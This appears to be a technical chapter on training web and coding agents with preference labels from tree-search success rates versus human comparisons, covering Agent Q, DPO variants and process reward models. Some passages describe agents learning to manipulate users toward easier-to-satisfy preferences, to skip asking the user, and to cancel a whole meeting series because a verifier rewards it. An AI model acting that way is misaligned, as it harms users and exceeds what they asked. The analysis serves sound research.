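In a reasoning task, a program can return to an earlier step by deleting the text that follows, but this does not undo a web agent's actions, such as changing pages, filling in forms and placing bookings. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) applied tree search and step-level DPO to web tasks. The team, from the company MultiOn and Stanford University, included Rafailov, who had led the work on DPO.

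At each step, the agent receives the current web page and a record of its earlier actions. It then writes a thought, a browser command such as a click, and an explanation. Before its first command, it also writes a plan. DPO trains on the probability of all this text together, so a label that depends on where a click led also changes the reasoning the model writes around the click.

The search works as follows:

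1. At each new page, the model proposes $K$ actions. The search considers no others, so an action that the model never proposes cannot appear in a pair.
2. The same base model, now in the role of critic, ranks the proposals. It picks the best one, then the best of those left, and continues until the ranking is complete. This ranking guides the first choice of action.
3. From then on, the search takes the action with the highest score under a rule called UCB1:

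$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1 + N(s,a)}}$$

4. The agent continues from the resulting page until the run ends. The reward $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. The search updates the average and the visit count of every action on the path:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{Q(s,a)\,N(s,a) + R}{N(s,a) + 1}, \qquad N(s,a) \leftarrow N(s,a) + 1$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the page, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search took action $a$ there. UCB1 is nearly the same as the UCT rule, but the added 1 keeps the bonus for an untried action finite, so the search can return to a promising action before it has tried all the others. All values start at zero.

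This value is a plain success rate. Before forming pairs, the program mixes it with the critic's ranking:

$$Q(s,a) = \alpha\,\tilde Q(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat Q(s,a)$$

In this formula, $\tilde Q$ is the success rate from the tree, $\hat Q$ is a number based on the action's place in the ranking, and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight, unrelated to the $\alpha$ of Xie and colleagues. The program compares every two actions tried on the same page and makes a pair only when their mixed values differ by more than a threshold. The action with the higher value becomes $a_w$ and the other becomes $a_l$.

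The critic's ranking can reverse the preference given by the search's success rates. After five passes, the coding agent's tree gave success rates of 0.67 for reading the log and 0.50 for editing at once. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the critic's first choice counts as 1 and its last as 0. If the critic puts reading the log first, the mixed values are 0.83 for reading and 0.25 for editing. If it puts editing first, they are 0.33 and 0.75, so editing at once becomes the preferred action even though it led to success less often.

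Mixing the critic's ranking with the success rate adds no human concern that is independent of the task. The developers prompt the critic to rank actions by how useful they are for completing the user's task, which is also what the success rate measures. The ranking is therefore a second forecast of success, available before any rollout. A critic that has learned from human writing may well rank a reckless action low, but the developers neither prompted it to do so nor updated it during training.

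### The theorem and the hard labels

Putta and colleagues justify training on these pairs with a theorem. Suppose that, for two actions in the same state, the label favours $a_w$ with probability

$$P(a_w \succ a_l \mid s) = \sigma\big(Q(s,a_w) - Q(s,a_l)\big)$$

Then the policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the best policy for the reinforcement learning objective with a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

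$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

This is the formula behind DPO with $Q$ in place of the reward. Under the reference policy, the coding agent reads the log 40 percent of the time. Under the best policy, it does so 64 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 99 percent with $\beta = 0.1$.

The theorem adapts a result from *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024), which uses advantages. The two versions agree because both actions start from the same state, so $V(s)$ cancels when one advantage is subtracted from the other. Both versions draw the preference label at random. For the coding agent, the label would favour the higher-valued action with probability $\sigma(0.50) = 0.62$, so 38 percent of the labels would favour editing at once. Success rates cannot differ by more than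 1, so even an action that always succeeds would be preferred to one that always fails in only 73 percent of comparisons.

Agent Q's algorithm always prefers the action with the higher value when the difference exceeds the threshold, instead of drawing the label at random. Like any bare preference pair, these hard labels leave out the size of the difference. They also remove the balance that $\beta$ should control. With random labels, the DPO loss has its minimum at a finite distance from the reference policy, but if the label always favors the same action, the loss keeps falling until the other action's probability reaches zero. In practice, a small learning rate or early stopping limits the damage, but then the stopping point determines the policy and the theorem no longer describes it.

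Azar and colleagues had already identified this weakness for human preferences. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), they showed in a small synthetic experiment that DPO can overfit where their own method, identity preference optimization (IPO), does not. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

$$\Big(\beta\,\big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

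$s$ again measures how much more likely training has made an output. The loss reaches zero when the gap in $s$ between the two outputs is one half, so training stops pushing them apart at that point. But this target is the same for every pair, so IPO doesn't recover the difference in success rates either.

Near-ties are also a problem because DPO takes every label as certain. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) analyses pairs with no real winner and finds that DPO can give high probability to tokens that never appear in a preferred output. Agent Q's threshold removes many such pairs, but the search is too noisy for it to remove them all. If two actions each succeed half the time and the search tries each five times, their measured success rates will differ by 0.4 or more in about 34 percent of searches. Each of those searches could produce a preference label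 even though neither action is better.

Noise in the value estimates makes the labels vary when the agent sees similar pages many times, because the preferred action can change between visits if two actions have close values. But a longer search makes the values more accurate and the labels more uniform, which moves the data further from the theorem's assumption. Drawing each label at random with the theorem's probability would fix the mismatch without any extra search.

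### What Agent Q achieved

The main test was booking restaurant tables on the live site OpenTable. A program generated the requests by combining restaurants, dates, times and user details. Bookings took 13.9 steps on average, about twice as many as WebShop purchases. A live site has no built-in score, so GPT-4-V, an OpenAI model that can read images, served as the verifier. It received a screenshot of the final page and a condensed history of the run, and checked four criteria:

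- The agent set the date and time correctly.
- It set the party size correctly.
- It entered the user's information correctly.
- It clicked the button that completes the reservation.

A run earned 1 if it met all four criteria and 0 otherwise. Putta and colleagues also wanted behaviour that the criteria don't cover, such as asking the user to choose between indoor and outdoor seating when the site offers both. An agent that guesses can still earn 1, so the reward doesn't encourage asking.

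The table gives the success rates. "Reinforced fine-tuning" here means a method like STaR. The three DPO versions all started from the fine-tuned model.

| Version | Success rate on OpenTable |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B before training | 18.6% |
| After reinforced fine-tuning on 600 successful runs | 67.2% |
| DPO on whole runs | 71.8% |
| DPO on steps, tree values only | 75.2% |
| DPO on steps, tree values and ranking (full Agent Q) | 81.7% |
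| Full Agent Q with search at run time | 95.4% |

Imitating successful runs added 48.6 points, most of the improvement from training, before any preference pairs were made. Comparing individual steps instead of whole runs then added 3.4 points over ordinary DPO, and the critic's ranking added another 6.5. The larger gain from the ranking suggests that success rates from a limited number of rollouts were a weak guide to individual clicks.

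Search at run time helped even more. The fine-tuned model reached 84.3 percent when it could search before acting, higher than the full Agent Q without search. Distilling search into the policy therefore captured most, but not all, of what search could add. Run-time search also requires the agent to go back and try alternatives, and Putta and colleagues warn that mistakes in payments or email may be hard to reverse.

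On WebShop, the gains were smaller. The starting model, xLAM-v0.1-r, had already trained on WebShop demonstrations and found the exact product 28.6 percent of the time. Reinforced fine-tuning raised this to 31.3 percent. For DPO on whole runs, Putta and colleagues report 37.5 percent in a figure caption and 40.6 percent in the text. Step-level labels added only 0.9 points over whole-run DPO. The researchers explain that WebShop runs are short enough for the model to learn from the final result which actions mattered. With search at run time, the trained agent reached 50.5 percent, just above the human average of 50.0 percent.

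On WebShop, the agent trained on whole runs nearly always chose the best match on the first page of search results and hardly ever used the "next" button. Pairs built from its own runs could do little to correct this habit, because they rarely contained an example of looking past the first page.

These success rates are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and 2024. The comparisons between versions should stay useful as evidence for longer, because the starting model and verifier were the same within each set.

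### A separate model for the scores

A developer can train a second model to score the agent's actions instead of changing the agent. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, ran a tree search on WebShop and on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require looking up several Wikipedia passages. They took the best run in each tree and, at each step, paired its action with the lowest-valued alternative. They then used DPO to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the pairs. At run time, the agent proposes five actions and carries out the one for which training has raised the log-probability most.

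With this scorer, the average WebShop reward of an agent based on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, rose from 0.30 to 0.61. ETO training on data from the same kind of search gave 0.53, and a scorer trained on whole runs instead of steps gave 0.50. The step-level scorer also helped agents it had not learned from, raising GPT-4-turbo from 0.58 to 0.64. This is useful because outside developers often cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can choose among its proposals.

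Despite its name, the Q-value model is trained on pairs to rank actions, so its scores don't estimate the chance of success. On new pairs, the model's rankings matched the search's labels 83 percent of the time on WebShop and 67 percent on HotPotQA. Zhai and colleagues attribute the lower figure to HotPotQA's all-or-nothing reward and to a rule that stopped the search at the first fully successful run. Under that rule, one lucky run can cause every action in it to be labeled as preferred.

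A more recent method, *GLIDE* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses neither the training nor the success rates. Three small open models propose actions in a tree search, and the program scores each proposal from the internal activity of the model that wrote it. A proposal scores well if the changes made by the model's successive layers point in a consistent direction and the model is confident in each token. To make scores from different models comparable, the program also ranks each score against recent ones from the same model. These signals tended to be stronger in successful runs. The system reached a 57 percent success rate on WebShop without an external verifier to guide its search. Because its value estimate measures the model's coherence and confidence while proposing an action, it is further from a human judgement of that action than a success rate is.

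### Training on the values themselves

If the labels come from numbers, converting the numbers to pairs discards information. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, left out the conversion. Their loss compares the change in an action's log-probability directly with its estimated value:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} - \big(r + \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

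Here $s'$ is the state after action $a$, $r$ is the reward for the step, and $\hat V$ is the value estimate from the search. When an action always leads to the same next state, $r + \hat V(s')$ is the action's $Q$, so the inner bracket is its advantage. If $\beta$ were 1, the target for the coding agent would be to make "read the log", with an advantage of $+0.30$, 1.35 times as likely as before, and "edit at once", with an advantage of $-0.20$, 0.82 times as likely. For an action with an advantage of $+0.03$, the target would be only 1.03 times. The procedure no longer uses preferences, although Zhang and colleagues still describe it as aligning the model with value estimates.

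The comparison with DPO was fairly direct because all the methods learned from the same search trees in the first round. DPO raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 74.6 to 75.3 percent, step-level DPO raised it to 76.6, and direct value optimization raised it to 80.6. For the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered accuracy from 85.4 to 82.7 percent, while direct value optimization raised it to 90.7. Direct value optimization still did better than DPO when both used one value or label per complete solution, so step-level feedback doesn't explain the whole difference.

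Zhang and colleagues also saw DPO lower the probability of the preferred solutions, as it often does. With direct value optimization, that probability rose steadily, because each good step has its own target, which training cannot meet by making a different step less likely.

Zhai and colleagues kept pairs, however, because they argued that a short search estimates $Q$ too roughly to fit the number itself, but well enough to separate good actions from bad ones. The experiments on direct value optimization support the first half of that argument. Inaccurate values noticeably lowered accuracy, and results were generally better with more than 40 search iterations per problem. The main experiments allowed up to 80, which is practical for school mathematics, where a rollout is a few lines of text, but slow for an agent that must load pages or run a test suite each time. Zhang and colleagues tested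 only mathematics and commonsense questions, so it is still unknown whether the advantage over pairs carries over to agents.

### A second concern in the label

All these methods reward little besides success. *DEPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a preference for short runs, because every extra step takes time and money. It builds on Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from separate examples marked "desirable" or "undesirable" instead of from pairs.

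A tree search with DeepSeek-V3 produced the runs. On WebShop, a desirable run had to earn the full reward, while undesirable runs earned between 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers discarded runs that scored lower, so even the undesirable examples were nearly successful. They then sorted runs by length, putting those with fewer than seven steps in the desirable set and those with more than seven in the undesirable set. Another language model rewrote the agent's thoughts so that the desirable runs also used fewer tokens per step.

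Length enters a second time in the loss, where each desirable run $\tau$ gets a bonus:

$$b(\tau) = \frac{\alpha_1}{\text{average tokens per step}} + \frac{\alpha_2}{\text{number of steps}}$$

With both weights at 3, a run of five steps averaging 60 tokens gets a bonus of $0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65$, and a run of six such steps gets 0.55. The bonus is constant for each run, so training cannot increase it. It changes only how strongly the run affects the model's updates. With the researchers' setting of $\beta = 0.2$, a bonus of 0.65 can change that effect by at most 14 percent in either direction. In theory, the seven-step rule should therefore matter more than the bonus.

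The results fit this only in part. In BabyAI, where an agent follows simple commands in a grid world, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 13.1 steps per run after imitation training. KTO without the bonus reduced this to 10.1 and DEPO to 9.3, so most of the reduction came without the bonus. For Qwen2.5 7B, KTO left the average unchanged at about 23 steps, while DEPO lowered it to 16.7 and raised the success rate from 58 to 75 percent. This effect is larger than the formula would suggest. On WebShop, DEPO used fewer tokens than imitation training with both models but took more steps, with Llama's average rising from 6.4 to 7.8.

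DEPO shows that a developer can build a goal other than success into a value-based label if a program can measure it. Steps are easy to count, but counting them penalizes every step. Under the seven-step rule, a desirable run has at most six steps, and asking a shopper to confirm an order would use one of them.

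## What a value-based label says and what a human comparison says

The DPO loss treats all preference pairs the same way, but a tree search and a person produce their labels differently, and a developer can draw different conclusions from each.

A value-based label means that one action led to success more often than another, under a particular reward, with a particular policy finishing the task, and over a particular number of rollouts. If $K_1$ of $N_1$ rollouts through action $a_1$ pass the verifier, and $K_2$ of $N_2$ through action $a_2$, then

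$$a_1 \succ a_2 \quad \text{when} \quad \frac{K_1}{N_1} > \frac{K_2}{N_2}$$

Changing any of the three conditions can reverse the label. The reward determines which rollouts count as successes. The continuation policy, which acts after the labelled action, determines how often the agent recovers from a bad start, so *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes the label as a function of that policy. Some developers deliberately use a second policy. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a method that adds a step's advantage under another policy to its success rate under the current one.

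The number of rollouts matters because a success count is a sample, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that repeating the procedure could give a different count.

A human comparison means that a person saw both options and chose one. The person may have been thinking about the task, the tone of an answer or the trouble a change would cause a colleague, but the label doesn't record any of these reasons.

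### Summed reward and regret

To learn from people's choices, researchers need a model of how people choose. Most work on preference training assumes that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the partial return model. For two clips $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$, it is

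$$P(\zeta_1 \succ \zeta_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\zeta_1} r - \sum_{\zeta_2} r\Big)$$

The summed-reward model is the Bradley-Terry model with the total reward inside each clip as the score. It ignores the state the agent is in when the clip ends. Knox and colleagues describe a clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall, ending just before the crash. In a second clip, a car in the same danger escapes with a scrape. The model gives the first clip a higher score because the scrape is the only damage that occurs within either clip.

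Their alternative is regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best available one:

$$\text{regret}(\zeta) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

$$P(\zeta_1 \succ \zeta_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\zeta_2) - \text{regret}(\zeta_1)\big)$$

The stars mark values under an optimal policy, and $A^*$ is the advantage under that policy. Suppose every step costs one point until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of $-2$, so the first model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The first clip has zero regret, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 percent of the time.

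The models also score lucky outcomes differently. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high summed reward, but it has positive regret because it was a poor decision.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. The researchers taught the participants these rewards as dollar amounts and let them play before asking which of two short clips they preferred. The final dataset had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, against 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57 percent to the choice a person made, and the summed-reward model about 54 percent.

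The experiment is evidence about how people compare clips when they already know the reward. It doesn't show what reward they would use on their own. The researchers also removed anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, which they took as a sign of confusion or inattention. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it left only people whose choices roughly fitted the reward they had been taught.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) lists a third model, in which people judge a clip by the change in expected return, and reports that both this model and regret fit human data better than summed reward. The choice between regret and summed reward hardly matters for complete chat answers, because the two give identical predictions when both options start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. It does matter for clips and single actions, which agent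 pipelines increasingly label. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people compare by regret but a developer fits a summed-reward model to their choices. The number that the developer calls a reward is then actually an advantage.

### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turned the regret model into a training method. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, with a weight $\alpha$. In that setting, the optimal policy and the optimal advantage determine each other:

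$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The regret model needs only advantages, so the policy's log-probabilities can take their place. Leaving out discounting, the loss for a preferred clip $\zeta^+$ and a dispreferred clip $\zeta^-$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_{\zeta^+} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \alpha \sum_{\zeta^-} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Big)\Big]$$

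This is close to the DPO loss applied to whole runs, but without the reference policy. On simulated robot tasks, the method performed as well as earlier approaches based on reinforcement learning, and it ran 1.6 times as fast.

Hejna and colleagues also proved that the method always learns the optimal policy for *some* reward function, however little preference data it has. With enough human comparisons of the kind the model assumes, that reward leads to the behaviour the person wants. If a planner supplies the labels, the policy will still be optimal for some reward, but there is no reason to expect that reward to be the person's.

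### The same ranking under a different reward

The regret model has a simple form when a person compares two actions from the same state, because $V^*(s)$ cancels:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid s) = \sigma\big(Q^*_H(s,a_1) - Q^*_H(s,a_2)\big)$$

The subscript $H$ marks values under the person's own reward. Agent Q's theorem assumes a ranking model of exactly this form, with the planner's $Q$ in place of the person's. So if people compare by regret, they also rank actions by value. In that case, value-based labels and human comparisons differ mainly in the reward, and any feature that the person cares about but the verifier omits can reverse the order.

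A smaller difference is who continues the task after the labelled action. Regret is calculated assuming optimal play, while a success rate depends on the agent that actually finishes the task. A perfect coding agent that edited the code immediately could still read the log afterwards, repair its edit and pass the test, so editing first and reading the log first would both have a value of 1 and no regret. A programmer who compared them by regret, using the verifier's own reward, would be indifferent. A search with the real agent would favour reading the log first, with a success rate of 80 percent against 30. People probably consider what this particular agent is likely to do next, which would bring the two labels closer.

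### What a ranking reveals about the reward

Since the reward is the main difference, it would help if a developer could work out from the labels which reward produced them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved how far this is possible for many kinds of data. They assumed unlimited data and asked which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged.

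| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data unchanged |
|---|---|
| Exact $Q$ of every action | Moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average |
| Exact advantage of every action | The same, plus bonuses for entering a state that the agent pays back on leaving it |
| Choices between clips, with Bradley-Terry noise | Only changes to transitions that can never happen |
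| Choices between clips, without noise | Changes to impossible transitions, multiplying every reward by a positive number and, in some environments, other changes that keep the rewards in order |

In the last two rows, noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones because Bradley-Terry noise depends on the size of the gap between two clips. The share of choices that go each way therefore measures how much better one clip is. Without noise, a large gap and a tiny one produce the same label every time. Real human errors don't follow the formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues warn that other kinds of noise may not reveal the size of the gap.

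They have no theorem about a bare ranking of actions, which is what most agent pipelines store. But they prove that anything computed from $Q$-values is at least as ambiguous as the $Q$-values themselves, and the same holds for advantages. The ranking therefore hides everything in the first two rows of the table, as well as the scale of the reward.

A value ranking can still show how outcomes trade off. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. If the value ranking puts the gamble first, the prize must be worth more than 10. A ranking of the three outcomes couldn't show this, because winning would rank first, playing safe second and losing third whether the prize was worth 9 or 11.

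In a fixed environment, much of the ambiguity is harmless, because every reward that fits the exact $Q$-values or advantages has the same optimal policies. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose a coding agent trains in a sandbox that restores every deleted folder from a snapshot. No loss is permanent there, so the labels fit a reward that heavily penalizes permanent loss just as well as one that ignores it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action has different consequences in the new environment, a reward that fits all the old $Q$-values can assign that action any average reward there. The proof requires a reward that depends on the state an action leads to, as any reward that penalizes lost files must.

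This limits what a developer can learn by checking a planner's labels against human ones. If programmers agreed with 95 percent of the labels from the sandbox, that would be good evidence that the labels suit the sandbox, but little evidence that the programmers and the verifier have the same criteria, since cases where their criteria conflict may never have come up.

### Correct steps and useful steps

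Value and human judgement can also differ when everyone agrees on the goal. In school mathematics, the verifier checks for the right answer, which the person also wants, but a person who marks a solution usually checks whether each step is correct. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), correctness depends on the steps so far, value is the estimated chance of a correct ending, and the two "could be orthogonal". A true statement has low value if it leads nowhere, and a wrong one may have high value if the model later ignores it. The difference is easy to miss because researchers use "process reward model" for models that predict either property, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes.

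In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured the difference on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. They trained one model to imitate human solutions and another with STaR, a method that keeps the model's own solutions whenever the final answer is right. The two models gave wrong final answers at similar rates, 22.3 percent for imitation and 23.5 percent for STaR. Among solutions with correct final answers, human raters found at least one faulty step in 11.4 percent of the imitation model's and 19.8 percent of the STaR model's.

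In one of these solutions, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly works out that he uses 6 masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by 2 and gets the right answer of 12 masks in two days. This solution would get the same value-based label as a sound one.

The error rates are rough. The STaR model's rate was 7.9 percent if both raters had to object and 31.7 percent if one was enough. The imitation model's rates were 4.8 and 18.0 percent, so the two ranges overlap.

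Uesato and colleagues also found evidence for outcome-based training. The predictions of a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the model's own training labels only 77 percent of the time. Recognising sound steps was apparently easier for the model than working out the answer. Training against this model, instead of directly against the answers, helped cut the rate of faulty reasoning to 5.5 percent. The researchers caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, undesirable behaviour may help the agent get a good rating.

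### Step labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) explicitly substitutes value for correctness by defining the quality of a reasoning step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, a language model called the completer finishes the solution from that point $N$ times. The hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach it. If two out of eight completions succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25. *StepWiser* (2025) describes such labels as estimates of each step's $Q$-value, which is accurate for the soft label.

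To check the labels, the researchers marked 160 steps by hand. With four completions per step, the hard labels matched the hand labels 86 percent of the time, but agreement fell with more completions. The drop makes sense if a capable completer sometimes recovers from a mistake. Suppose it reaches the right answer from a wrong step 10 percent of the time. The step then has a 34 percent chance of being marked good with four completions and a 57 percent chance with eight. The soft labels moved closer to human judgement as the number of completions grew.

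Training on these labels still raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH. The labels also worked better than PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels, for picking out correct solutions to MATH problems. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data, and to PRM800K's labels covering GPT-4's solutions instead of those of the open models in the test. A later paper, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), keeps the rule that a partial solution counts as correct if one rollout from it succeeds, and explicitly sets false positives aside. Its method uses a binary search to find the first error with fewer rollouts.

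In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team trained three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, one each on step labels from rollouts, a language-model judge and people. They tested whether each version could find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there was none. They also tested how well it picked the best of eight solutions, scored only on the final answer. The table shows the averages.

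| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding errors (F1 score) | Best of eight (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. Training on human labels gave the best error detection and used the least data, while training on the Qwen team's rollout labels gave the best answer selection. The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which use the same solutions and differ only in the labeller. The human labels come from another dataset, so differences in the solutions could explain part of their lead. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2 percent, higher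 than all four models.

The two tests disagree because the second gives full credit to a correct answer even when the reasoning is bad. A scorer is not penalized for overlooking bad reasoning, and may reject a correct answer if it notices the flaw. The researchers tested this on flawed solutions with correct answers. On 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH, a hard problem set, the model trained on human labels found the error in 28.2 percent of cases, compared with 1.2 percent for the model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

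The score for a whole solution also had to be calculated differently for the rollout-trained models. Multiplying the step scores works well for models trained on human labels, since each score is roughly the probability that its step is correct. With rollout labels, using only the last step's score worked better, because each score is already a forecast of the final result and the last one is based on the most information.

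As a remedy, the Qwen team kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40 percent of the data, and a model trained on it found errors roughly as well as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels.

Stronger models still get right answers in ways that an expert would reject. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 8.2 and 44.1 percent of the correct answers given by frontier models on hard science problems came from shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search. These percentages are approximate, because the automatic judge used to produce them matched human experts on only about three quarters of solutions. In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root and tested nearby numbers until a set of primes fitted.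 Whether that search is a good solution depends on whether the person wanted just the primes or a derivation, which is again a difference in the reward.

Ren and colleagues studied evaluation, not training, but an outcome reward used in training can't distinguish these cases either. *FAPO* (2025) tracked flawed solutions with correct answers during reinforcement learning and found that they persisted throughout. These solutions sped up learning early on, because the model could not yet produce sound ones, but may have held it back later by reinforcing unreliable reasoning.

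### Where human comparisons are worse

People disagree and make mistakes, so it would be wrong to treat their labels as the truth and value-based labels as an inferior copy. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20 percent of their human step labels because the annotators agreed too rarely with others or the problems were ambiguous, even though these were grade-school problems and the annotators had a reference solution. Their step labels also measured more than correctness. Annotators had to mark a step as a major mistake if it was wrong or if the model would have to undo it to reach the solution, which is a judgment about the step's value.

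People can also judge only what they see or can foresee. The regret model assumes that they recognise optimal behaviour, which Knox and colleagues admit is less true of people with less expertise. A person comparing two clicks on an unfamiliar booking site has to guess how each will turn out, whereas a planner can try both many times. This also makes a lucky result less likely to pass for a good decision. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned to beat a network trained on expert moves.

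If a person's approval decides the label, training favours whatever wins approval, including flattery, agreement and confident phrasing. Value-based labels avoid this problem if the verifier is a test suite, but not if it is a satisfaction rating. Uesato and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an assistant that steers its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. A value-based label would credit every early action that led to a better rating later, whereas a person who judged each action separately, without waiting for the rating, would not. On long tasks, value-based labels can therefore make manipulation a bigger problem than human comparisons do.

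Uesato and colleagues suggest judging outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and judging the process otherwise. Their example is chip layout, where software can optimise measures such as power use and area, but judging each design step would take detailed expert knowledge. Board games meet the condition almost perfectly. In mathematics, checking the final answer is enough for someone who needs only the answer, but not for a student who needs to follow the reasoning. For the coding agent, a passing test is a reliable but incomplete measure, and running more rollouts doesn't make it complete.

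## When a value estimate registers a human concern

Labels can reflect a human concern even when the verifier leaves it out. They depend on the agent's success rate, so they favour respecting the concern if ignoring it makes the agent fail more often, and favour ignoring it if that makes the agent succeed more often. The following example and its numbers are invented.

### Moving one meeting

A user asks a calendar agent to move one meeting to 11:00. The meeting belongs to a weekly series, and the user wants the other weeks left alone. The verifier checks only that a meeting exists at 11:00. The planner runs 20 rollouts through each of three opening actions.

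| Opening action | Rollouts that pass | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the event | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |
| Cancel the whole series and make a new event | 19 of 20 | 0.95 |
| Ask the user first | 12 of 20 | 0.60 |

Asking scores badly because the simulation has no user to answer. In eight rollouts the agent waits until it runs out of steps, and in the other twelve it stops waiting and moves the meeting anyway. Cancelling scores slightly better than editing, perhaps because creating a new event avoids the dialog box for choosing whether a change applies to one week or all of them.

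Suppose the program, like Agent Q, pairs two actions only when their values differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, it makes two pairs, and asking is the dispreferred action in both. The values of editing and cancelling are too close to form a pair. With a threshold of 0.03, the program adds a third pair, in which cancelling the series is preferred to editing the event.

That third label depends on a single rollout. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

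$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{20} + \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{20}} \approx 0.08$$

which is larger than the gap of 0.05. If both actions really succeeded 92.5 percent of the time, their counts would still differ in about three quarters of searches, and each of those searches would produce a label.

Suppose the estimates are exactly right. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{Q/\beta}$, by Agent Q's theorem. If the reference policy chooses each action a third of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained agent edits the event in 37 percent of cases, cancels the series in 61 percent and asks in 2 percent. Putta and colleagues gave their booking agent a command to ask the user for help, but an agent with this option can still learn from such labels not to use it.

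A developer who notices the problem could subtract 0.5 from the value of cancelling to account for the destroyed series. The agent would then edit in 94 percent of cases, cancel in 1 percent and ask in 5 percent. Any deduction above 0.05 would put editing first. Asking would still be rare because the deduction doesn't address the missing user.

### The four cases

Whether training supports a concern depends on $\Delta Q$, the value of respecting it minus the value of ignoring it. Under the theorem's best policy, training multiplies the odds of respecting the concern by $e^{\Delta Q/\beta}$. The table applies this to the calendar agent, again with $\beta = 0.1$.

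| Relation to the reward | Example | $\Delta Q$ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | Keeping the series, with the deduction of 0.5 | +0.45 | 90 |
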